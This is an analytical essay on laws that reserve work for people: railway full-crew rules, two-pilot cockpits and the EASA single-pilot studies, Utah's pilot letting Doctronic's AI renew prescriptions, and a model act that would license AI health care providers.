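A fixed-staffing rule ties the number of jobs to the number of trains or flights, whereas video calls let one notary serve more customers. American railways have been subject to such staffing rules for more than a century, and airlines for most of that time. Even so, crews in both industries have shrunk from about five people to two.

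### Full-crew laws and the fireman on the diesel

From the late nineteenth century, railway unions persuaded many American states to pass full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew for each train. From 1907, Arkansas required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on longer freight trains, and in 1913 it set a minimum size for crews that moved cars in rail yards. Both laws exempted short railways.

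Firemen fed the fires of steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no fire to feed, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the unions to put a fireman on all but the lightest diesels. This cost little at the time because the railroads owned few of them. Twenty years later, diesels pulled almost every American train, and tens of thousands of firemen rode in them. The unions said that a fireman watched the track from the left side of the cab, looked after the engines and could take over if the engineer fell ill. The railroads replied that a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could keep watch too.

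In 1959 the railroads demanded the right to drop firemen, and in 1962 a presidential commission largely sided with them. The unions refused and prepared to strike. In August 1963, hours before a national strike, Congress ordered compulsory arbitration, which it had never done in peacetime. That November the arbitrators let the railroads remove up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work. Firemen with less than two years' service could lose their jobs with severance pay. Those with two to ten years had a right to a comparable job, and those with more than ten could stay until they retired, died or were promoted. The railroads cut about 18,000 firemen's jobs in the two years the award lasted.

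The award overrode the union contracts but not the state laws, so trains in Arkansas still had to carry firemen. The railroads sued, and a lower court agreed that the extra men added almost nothing to safety. In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the laws. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the evidence on safety conflicted and that elected legislators should settle the question.

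The railroads had more success with voters and legislators. Californians repealed their full-crew law in a 1964 referendum. Washington State's voters and New York's legislature repealed theirs in 1966, and Arkansas did so in the early 1970s. In 1972 the firemen's union agreed to let the remaining jobs disappear as the people who held them left.

The fireman's job lasted for 35 years after the 1937 agreement. The contract and the statutes did not save it, but the firemen won work until retirement for the older men by threatening to stop the trains. The youngest got severance pay.

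### The two-person train rule

Railroads cut brakemen next, as electronic devices replaced the caboose and its crew at the end of the train. The typical crew shrank from around five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). The two are an engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

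No federal rule required a conductor, and the job depended mainly on union contracts. In 2014 BNSF, one of the largest railroads, offered a union a deal that would have allowed one-person crews on much of the railroad's network, but the members voted it down. Union Pacific has since proposed moving conductors into trucks so that one conductor could help several trains.

Two oil-train accidents in 2013 drew regulators' attention to crew size. In July, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. In December, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, where a crew of several people kept the fire from spreading. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, during President Trump's first term, because its accident data did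 not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not answered the safety concerns that most commenters raised.

The final push came after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. Reuters reports that unions fought to keep crew levels while railroad safety was under intense scrutiny. But the East Palestine train had three people in the cab, so the accident provides little evidence about the danger of having only one. The Lac-Mégantic evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the engineer had parked the train for the night and left it, and Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster.

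The FRA issued its rule in April 2024, after receiving about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. That count reflects how well the supporters had organised and is weak evidence about safety. The agency gave better reasons. According to METRO Magazine, it said that a second crew member performs safety functions that could be lost with a smaller crew, and that railroads could otherwise switch to one person without assessing the risk or even telling the regulator.

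The rule requires two people aboard by default, but it has several ways out:

| Railroad | What it must do to run one-person trains |
|---|---|
| Small or regional, already doing so for two years | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules |
| Small or regional, starting now without hazardous cargo | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules |
| Any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo this way | Get FRA approval |
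| One of the largest railroads | Get FRA approval |

For approval to run a train with one person, a railroad must submit a risk assessment, and the FRA must conclude that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The train also needs an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then brakes the train if the engineer stops moving the controls. Arkansas's full-crew laws stayed in force until they were repealed, but the FRA can let the largest railroads cut their crews one application at a time, without changing the rule, if it accepts that the technology is good enough.

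Six railroads and two trade groups sued, but on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority held that the agency could decide when a safety rule was necessary and did not have to meet a strict standard of evidence. According to *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote in dissent that the agency's research had drawn no link between crew size and accidents, and that the agency had ignored the cost of the extra workers. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* adds that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. Curley's *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (2026) reports that the industry asked the full court in September to rehear the case. The rule stays in force in the meantime.

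The accident record changed little between 2019 and 2024, but the agency drew opposite conclusions from it because it had shifted the burden of proof. In 2019, supporters of a rule had to show that trains with one crew member were more dangerous, whereas since 2024 large railroads have had to show that such trains are as safe as those with two.

The second Trump administration then defended the rule, though the first had withdrawn the earlier proposal. The BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, gave the administration "full credit" for this. Railway workers have kept allies in both parties, and that support may do more than the safety data to keep the conductor aboard. European freight trains commonly run with a single driver, so a government that wanted to drop the rule could easily find evidence for doing so.

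### From five people on the flight deck to two

An airliner crossing an ocean in the late 1940s could carry five people on the flight deck. Three of those positions later disappeared, each after equipment let the pilots do the work themselves.

| Job | What replaced it | When it went |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Mostly by the 1950s |
| Navigator | Radar-based and inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
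| Flight engineer | Computers that watch the engines, fuel and electrics | New types from the early 1980s |

In 1948 American regulators required a flight engineer on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds, using weight as a crude measure of complexity. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload. Jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 could then fly with two pilots.

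The flight engineers' small union spent years fighting the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), over who should hold the third cockpit seat. The pilots largely won, and once ALPA's own members held the seat, the union defended it hard. United Airlines flew its 737s with three people in the cockpit for more than a decade, and pilots at Wien Air Alaska struck for almost two years from 1977 over a third crew member on their 737s.

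The dispute reached a crisis when the FAA approved a larger DC-9 for two pilots in 1980, while Boeing and Airbus were designing new wide-body jets. ALPA threatened a nationwide shutdown. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, chaired by former FAA head John McLucas, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings.

The task force delivered its report that July. Its members compared the accident records of jets flown by two and by three people and found no sign that the third made flights safer. They also judged that two pilots could manage the new cockpits, where computers would monitor the aircraft's systems and show faults on screens. They concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the new jets. Boeing converted 767s that it had already built with a third seat. The Australian airline Ansett, under pressure from its unions, ordered 767s with a flight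 engineer's station anyway.

Flight engineers stayed on older aircraft after the finding because the safety certificate for each aircraft type sets its minimum crew. Northwest Airlines was still flying passengers in DC-10s with flight engineers in January 2007, more than 25 years after the task force reported.

### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers now want approval for aircraft that one pilot can fly for part of a journey. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the rulemaking page of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA has studied two proposals. In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. In *single-pilot operations*, only one pilot is aboard.

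The first proposal would save money on long flights, which now carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep while two fly. Suppose an airline operates twenty 12-hour flights a day with three pilots each, and a pilot can fly 800 hours a year. The airline needs about 330 pilots, but would need only about 220 with two on each flight. In 2021 Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on flying the A350 this way and hoped to start in 2025.

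But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found that airlines should expect little economic benefit from smaller crews unless regulators also lengthen the hours that pilots may work. They saw no sign of such a change in their three-year study, which EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace centres. Limits on duty time thus keep a third and fourth pilot on long flights, though the two-pilot rule gets most of the attention.

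The study compared flights where one pilot was resting with flights where two were at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments, one in an A320 and one in an A350. In the concept they tested, a pilot left the flight deck for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed before taking over again.

The first concern about flying with one pilot is that the pilot may fall ill. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. Aviation doctors usually express this risk per flight hour. On that basis, airlines flying ten million hours a year with one pilot at the controls could expect up to ten such cases a year. Manufacturers of large aircraft have to show that an equipment failure that would destroy the aircraft is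 likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To hold illness to the same standard, the system that takes over from an incapacitated pilot would have to work in at least 999 cases out of 1,000.

The system would also have to notice the problem, which took a fellow pilot an average of 90 seconds in one simulation. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweat or an illogical action, and can ask a question. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for strange inputs fails because a pilot may make no inputs for long stretches of the cruise.

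Fatigue was harder to measure. People who have just woken think less clearly, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred a woken pilot from acting or making decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants struggled to follow this rule during an emergency. The experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, but few pilots took part. In one test, crews handled an engine fire equally well with or without an interrupted rest beforehand, though the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

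It is unclear whether pilots would be better rested. Airbus presents the idea as a remedy for fatigue. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), cites early research from the same project as showing that the pilot left alone becomes more tired. Rutten and colleagues concluded that their study could not answer the question.

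The clearest finding was about cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. In one scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected it until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Software could check predictable tasks, but the researchers knew of no technology that could check every decision.

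Toilet breaks were also an obstacle. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more often than once every two and a half hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots. This doesn't prove that eMCO is dangerous. The researchers could not judge some of the planned systems because manufacturers had not shared the details. The manufacturers had to prove that their proposal was safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

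### What regulators, manufacturers and unions have done since

EASA accepted the conclusion in 2025 and shifted its rulemaking to a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness and health. Airlines would first use it with two pilots. Niles, in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, called this a pause and noted that manufacturers were already working on the technology that EASA found missing. Under this plan, regulators will later use data from two-pilot crews to decide whether the second pilot is still necessary.

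*RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for ALPA, credits the pilots' unions, which had campaigned hard, with stalling a plan to fly the A350 with fewer pilots by 2026. The campaign also affected the study. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes the topic as very sensitive. At EASA's request, the project stopped updating its website and did not open a LinkedIn account, and EASA kept the project's researchers away from public conferences. Pilots' groups, Airbus and other manufacturers still advised the researchers privately.

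The unions also took their case to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets minimum standards for flights between countries. They expected a fight at its 2025 assembly, but supporters of eMCO submitted no proposal. Francis quotes ALPA's president as saying that the supporters held back because pilots were too well prepared. The unfavorable findings of EASA's study a few months earlier may explain the lack of a proposal equally well.

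ICAO has not changed its position since. The Council of the EU's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) summarises the changes planned for ICAO's standards on commercial aeroplanes. They concern matters such as flight recorders and emergency locators, and none alters the size of the crew.

In the United States, 190 members of the House and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA, a pilots' union, had already helped defeat a 2018 proposal in Congress for research into single-pilot cargo aircraft.

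The FAA had long let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the jets' certificates call for two pilots. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would end these exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA found that many of the companies that trained the pilots had broken the conditions of the exemptions, and that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations designed for one.

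That comparison suggests that a cockpit designed for two pilots is poorly suited to one, but it does not show how much a second pilot would have helped, because both groups flew alone. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* adds that the FAA counted aircraft rather than hours flown, so the older jets would look worse if their owners used them more. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, has said he is open to restoring the exemptions if someone can show an equivalent level of safety.

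At the end of 2026, both the EU and the United States require two pilots on every airliner, and neither has set a date for changing that. But Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards AI requirements for particular parts of aviation. A concept paper it published in June covers operations in which the human is remote or absent.

### Why the second pilot is still there

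The official reason for these laws is safety, and the evidence for it is strong today. A pilot flying alone at cruise would have much the same task as Rafaela Vasquez had in Uber's self-driving test car, watching a system that rarely fails. A second person in the cockpit can also protect passengers from the first. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

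Better automation would gradually weaken this reason. An alerter can already stop a train when its engineer collapses, and driverless trains have carried iron ore across Western Australia since 2018. Aircraft are harder to automate because they cannot stop in flight, but systems that can land a small aircraft by themselves are on the market. One landed a turboprop in Colorado during an emergency in December 2025. Airbus has tested automatic diversion and landing on an A350.

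Proving that automation can safely replace the second pilot would take much longer than building it. If *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Airlines have recently had roughly one fatal accident in every five million flights. Showing from experience alone that one pilot is no worse than two would therefore take about 15 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident. Regulators will have to rely on simulators and indirect data, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. As long as manufacturers must prove that one pilot is safe enough, the law can keep a second pilot aboard even after there is no technical reason to have one.

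Union strength explains why airliners still carry a second pilot. Pilots are well organised, their strikes cause immediate disruption, and politicians of both American parties have backed them. The flight engineers' small union had much less power and lost its seat to the pilots long before computers arrived in the cockpit. But the circularity objection applies here too, because a law that halved the crew would also shrink the union. ALPA's strength also failed to save the third seat in 1981, once the union had promised to accept the verdict of outside experts.

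International rules change slowly. ICAO's standards bar commercial flights by a single pilot at night or on instruments, except in small propeller aircraft. A country can file a formal difference from a standard, but others might then refuse to let its single-pilot airliners in. Airlines can't easily avoid the rules by re-registering their aircraft abroad, as shipowners do with ships. The rules would probably last for some years even as automation improves, because a few determined governments can delay a consensus to change them. They offer less protection on domestic routes in a large country, where one government could act alone.

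Passenger opinion is the least certain of the four. In a 2017 UBS survey of about 8,000 people, 54 percent said they would be unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17 percent said they would be likely to. The question was about having no pilot at all, and people don't always act on what they tell a survey. Few passengers noticed when the flight engineer left, and people in several cities now ride in driverless trains and taxis. Freight airlines would be the natural place to start, since they have no passengers to object.

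If regulators did approve a single-pilot airliner in the 2030s, airlines would keep flying planes with today's cockpits for decades, as Northwest did with its DC-10s. Most pilots flying now could finish their careers in a two-person crew. The jobs lost would be those of people not yet hired or only just started, like the firemen with less than two years' service in 1963.

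## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a licensing rule suspended by agreement

Airlines still need two pilots partly because manufacturers must first prove that one would be safe enough. Utah, by contrast, is letting patients use an AI system for prescription renewals while the state collects evidence of its safety. The system, built by the startup Doctronic, went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and now handles renewals that state law reserves to licensed prescribers. Two state officials authorized this by signing a contract with the company, and the legislature did not amend the law on medical practice.

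### A promise not to enforce the law

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce and let it run a regulatory sandbox, like the one the state's Supreme Court had opened for legal services. A company signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the office and the agency concerned. The agreement lets the company use its software even where a law might otherwise prevent it. Applicants must show they have the expertise, the money and a plan to limit the risks, and that the benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. Agreements last up to 12 months, and the office may extend them twice or end them at any time, for any reason.

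The agency in Doctronic's case was the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's rules on doctors. The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The Division promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal, and to waive some telehealth rules. It also promises not to discipline Doctronic's doctors for unprofessional conduct if all they did was let the renewals list them as prescribers.

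These promises apply only while the company follows the contract, and they bind only the Division. Injured patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. Anyone else in Utah who prescribes without a licence is still breaking the law.

The promise about named prescribers goes furthest, because Utah has agreed in advance that a prescriber need not decide anything. In the later phases of the pilot, the AI will decide alone, but a Doctronic doctor will still be named on the prescription, according to Drug Topics (2026). Patients suing Cigna, by contrast, dispute whether its doctors really made the decisions they signed. In Utah the named doctor will have to do less than a notary, who must at least watch someone sign.

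### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient's prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, has run out. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website, sees a notice that she is dealing with an AI, and proves her identity through an outside service. She then photographs the pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label, checks that the name is hers, and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

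Next, the chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. She can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it back to one of the company's doctors. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal and a free video visit for patients whose requests the AI does not clear.

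The software may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

### Which phase applies

The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
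| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on the details. Medical Economics reported that doctors must review the first 250 decisions for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 percent of cases. The contract is more reliable than these accounts unless the parties have amended it.

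Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, so doctors were still approving every renewal. The company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to full automation soon. The contract's first 12 months ran until late October 2026, and it could be extended once, on request, by up to a year.

The contract requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no minimum agreement rate for moving to the next phase.

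### Five months of data

In May 2026 the state published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these cases, bringing the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97 percent. The AI referred the other 28 percent of all cases to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors judged 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

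For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly the following:

| AI's decision | Doctors' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral appropriate | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Overly cautious | 9 |

So the AI was too cautious more often than it was too quick to renew. But the second review, which brought the figure from 91 to 97 percent, could only have raised it, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. Nobody reports a second review of the renewals that the first doctor approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had not asked about.

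Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the pilot followed the contract, phase one covers at most 250 patients. With one request each, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. Even if none harmed anyone, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 3/180, or one in 60, by the same rule that applies to accident-free flights. A doctor also checked each renewal before a pharmacist dispensed it, so a clean record in phase one would be weak evidence of what would happen without that check.

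After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office relied on the company's own analysis to rate the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

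When Mello (2026) reviewed the contract in March for *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, there were no plans for an independent evaluation. One has since begun, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. The slides also report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

Judging by the same figures, in phase three, the final phase, doctors would still see the 28 of every 100 requests that are referred, plus a sample of four to seven renewals. If the company eliminated the overly cautious referrals, as it says it can, doctors would see about a quarter of all requests. That is far more human work than Cigna's system required, but the company has a financial reason to refer fewer cases because it offers referred patients a free visit.

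### What the software cannot see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not blood tests, hospital notes or a diagnosis the patient forgets to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, that these gaps matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. A dose of lisinopril that was right a year ago may be wrong if the patient's kidneys have since weakened.

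The office replied that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors clear queues of requests with little review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency 30-day refill without calling the prescriber. About 22 percent of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider. The office therefore decided not to require full medical records for renewal. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why any declined.

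This comparison is reasonable for a patient who would otherwise go without the drug, but weaker for one who has a doctor and uses the chatbot because it is quicker. Mello points out that doctors use a prescription's expiry to bring patients in for a check-up, when they may notice other problems. Doctronic's patients must still see a clinician periodically, but that clinician may not be the doctor who knows them.

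The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for some drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding, and see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Under the existing terms, patients might have been able to sue only the doctor whose name was on the prescription.

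### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, made up of doctors and physician assistants, advises the Division on licensing. Its chair, Alan Smith, says its members learned of the pilot from news reports in January. In March, members told Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, that Doctronic was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Smith said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

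On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that nobody had consulted them, and accused the state of letting financial motives override patient safety.

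Boyd and the head of the Division refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. A doctor was still approving every renewal, the company reported monthly, and the office could cancel the contract. They denied any financial motive and reminded the members that the board's role was advisory and that it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. The department told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board.

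The state was right that phase one kept a doctor in every decision, but that doesn't address the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The board had been left out, as it said, and two weeks later the state conceded in a memorandum much of the board's medical argument about missing information. But the board did not compare the risk of an AI renewal with the risk that a patient who can't get an appointment will stop taking the drug. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-chief executive attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but the pilot hasn't shown how many of those patients it would reach.

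Individual doctors cannot opt out either, Boyd told the board, because Doctronic sells directly to patients, who decide whether to use it. If a doctor refuses to renew a drug until the patient comes in for a blood test, the patient may now be able to renew it through Doctronic anyway. Doctors have mixed financial incentives because they lose some paid visits but may also get fewer renewal requests by email, which Mello notes are unpaid and add to an already heavy workload.

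The wider profession sided with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board in June to press for physician oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, called the pilot the start of a slippery slope that might lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the doctors as obstructing affordable care. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot. He thought that even after patients had taken the risk, the data might be too poor to show whether the pilot was safe.

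### The federal question

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law generally allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that makes treatment decisions. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

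Keeping a doctor's name on each prescription may help with the first of these federal rules, since a licensed person appears to have issued it. No court has decided whether that is enough when the doctor had no part in the decision. The question has had little practical effect so far because the FDA does not plan to intervene, or has at least signalled as much. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports this signal. The pilot therefore depends on both the state's written promise not to enforce its law and an informal signal from the FDA, which a new commissioner could withdraw without consulting Utah.

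### First prescriptions and large hospitals

According to Reason, Utah also has an agreement with Legion Health, an online platform that uses AI for simple refills of mental health medicines. In October 2026 the state announced agreements with three more companies. Nolla Health's AI may issue both first prescriptions and refills for mild and moderate acne, but only for treatments applied to the skin. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Doctors will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its decisions daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). After that, doctors will check a sample each week. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The company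 says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations.

This is a modest extension medically, because acne creams are less dangerous than blood thinners, but it is a bigger step legally. Doctronic's patients all have a prescription that a human wrote, while Nolla's AI can decide that someone should start a drug. The slope Whyte described has so far gone from renewals to first prescriptions in under a year.

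The other two pilots had not begun by early October. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will use AI to help design pelvic-floor therapy for women, so that a few remote physical therapists can treat more patients. August AI's agreement includes outside evaluators, better links to medical records and a formula for ranking drugs by risk. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Boyd presented these as lessons from the Doctronic pilot.

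Two large hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also signed a master agreement that lets them test AI tools and report the results. State officials expect most patients to encounter the technology through these systems. Intermountain's chief strategy officer said that up to 40 percent of today's providers will have retired by 2035 and that training isn't producing replacements fast enough. According to the state's slides, there are about 40 more pilot proposals, and officials hope that other states will accept Utah's results.

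### Who controls a reserved task

Utah's doctors still have their legal monopoly on prescribing, but they don't control its enforcement. Reserving work for a profession depends on an agency that is willing to act against people who do it without a licence. In Utah that agency belongs to the same department as the office that promotes AI pilots, and the doctors on the licensing board can only advise the agency. The sandbox law was easy to pass because it applied to every industry and named no profession, so doctors had less reason to fight it in 2024 than they would have had to fight a bill allowing software to prescribe.

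Refusing together would not have helped the doctors much either. South Korea's trainee doctors had leverage because hospitals could not run without them. Doctronic needs only enough doctors to review a few hundred patients and handle referrals, and it told the state in its proposal that its network already included more than 100 in Utah. The company would probably find a willing doctor even if 99 in 100 refused.

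The board's protest had some effect. The state set up a joint working group with the board and invited its members to help assess the new proposals. The stricter rules for blood thinners and steroids respond partly to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public, and some of them require a visit to a doctor. But the state rejected their claim to a veto, and the AI office can change the terms that preserve this work for doctors.

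Doctors may have more success opposing AI prescribing in the legislature. A company can hold an agreement for three years at most, and continuing AI prescribing after that would require a change in the law, such as the bills to license AI as a health care provider. Doctors could lobby openly against such a change, but by then legislators will have the results of the pilots. The AI office must report them to a legislative committee before 30 November each year, along with any new laws it recommends.

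## Bills to license AI as a health care provider, and bills to forbid it

Companies in Utah can use AI to prescribe under a state agreement for at most three years. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, wants states to make such permission permanent by giving the companies their own licence. Organisations of doctors, nurses and therapists want legislators to keep medical decisions with people. Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* (2026) counts more than 250 bills on AI and health care in 43 states.

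### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a template that a state legislator can introduce with few changes. It would license companies to offer medical services through software, as a new kind of health care provider called an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". At the highest level, "fully autonomous" AI may "independently diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe without the necessity of human supervision" in each case, and may order any prescription drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

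The state has 30 days to tell a company that its application is incomplete and 90 more to decide. If officials miss the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence automatically once it swears that it meets the insurance and safety requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

All first licences are provisional, normally for two years. To get a full one, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. In the meantime the state may limit the number of patients, restrict the service to certain counties or require a physician to review a set number of cases, much as Utah did. The limits on patient numbers and counties do not apply to consenting patients who meet one of six conditions, such as having several chronic illnesses or living in an area that the federal government designates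 as short of health professionals. About 75 million Americans live in areas short of primary care doctors. A licensed physician must confirm that the patient qualifies, but the clause doesn't require that physician to be independent of the company.

A rule that materially narrows what the AI may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and written findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that no milder rule would be enough. A rule that loosens the limits needs neither. The governor appoints the board's nine members and can dismiss them at any time. Four must be licensed clinicians, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology or patient safety. A two-thirds vote takes six members, so the four experts could block a restriction that all the clinicians and the public member supported.

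The act bars other licensing boards from making rules or disciplining people in ways that restrict the use of a licensed AI service. Utah's medical board could only advise the state, but a medical board under this act would also lose some of its power over its own members, at least when they rely on the AI.

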